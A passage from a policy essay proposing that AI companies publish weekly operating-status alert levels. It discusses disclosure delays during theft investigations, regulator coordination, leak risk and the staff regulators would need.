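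A shared standard could also be too low. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the whole industry. But they calculated that a company adopting the best practice already in use on every criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median. Regulators could therefore require much more than the typical framework includes, using only practices that some companies already follow.

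Companies can adopt a common scale before they agree on shared triggers. Until they have both, readers should compare a company's status with its own past status rather than with its rivals'.

### Publishing "normal" and extending a delay

If companies publish only raised levels, readers who see no report cannot tell whether the level stayed normal or the report is late. Publishing the level every week, even when it is "normal", solves this, because a company hiding a pause would have to publish a false statement instead of staying silent.

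Weekly reports are awkward while a company secretly investigates a theft, because skipping one gives the thief a hint and publishing "normal" may be a lie. One solution is to make operating status cover only training, testing and releases, so that a secret investigation doesn't change it. Another is to publish every report seven days late, so that a short investigation leaves no suspicious gap. Under that rule, the public would have learned of the September pause on the 27th, two days later than it did.

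Someone outside the company should have to approve any longer delay. A rule might let a company hold back news of an active attack for seven days if it told the regulator immediately. An official could then add 30 days, and later another 30, after finding in writing that publication would help the attacker, for a maximum of 67 days. The Justice Department let AT&T wait longer than that in 2024, so a firm limit would sometimes force publication before officials were comfortable with it.

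The technical reasons for an alert level may need a different deadline from the level itself. OpenAI published its full technical report on the Hugging Face break-in 36 days after its first account, so it would have missed a 30-day deadline. A company could publish what it knew by the deadline and correct the details later, so that waiting for a complete report doesn't become an excuse for publishing nothing.

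### Which regulator, and what if it does nothing?

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes the commitments AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul as emphasising public transparency, with more detail for trusted actors, including home governments. A company's home government is the obvious one to tell during a theft, because its police and intelligence agencies can help. But the danger may fall in another country, as when agents from OpenAI, an American company, filled a German wiki.

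Sending the full file to every affected country would create more chances for a leak. If each regulator had a 2% chance of leaking a file, and five received it, the chance of at least one leak would be

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%.

The 2% is invented, and the calculation assumes that leaks are independent. One regulator could hold the full file and give the others the status and a short summary on the same day. The others could then ask questions if the lead regulator seemed to be protecting a domestic company.

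The work might need only a few staff. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that six companies each changed their level once a month and each file took an analyst ten working days to check. That would come to 6 × 12 × 10 = 720 days a year, or three to four full-time analysts. Finding people who can judge the evidence would be harder, because AI companies want to hire them too.

A more serious problem is that regulators may lack the will to act, especially if only they are told the level. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had plenty of information and still moved too slowly. As a safeguard, the company would have to publish its level and a summary of the reasons if the regulator had not confirmed within 14 days that it had checked the file, unless an official had extended the delay because of an active attack. A regulator could still approve files without reading them. An embedded assessor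 might notice this, but could warn the public only if they had a right to publish that neither the company nor the regulator could block.
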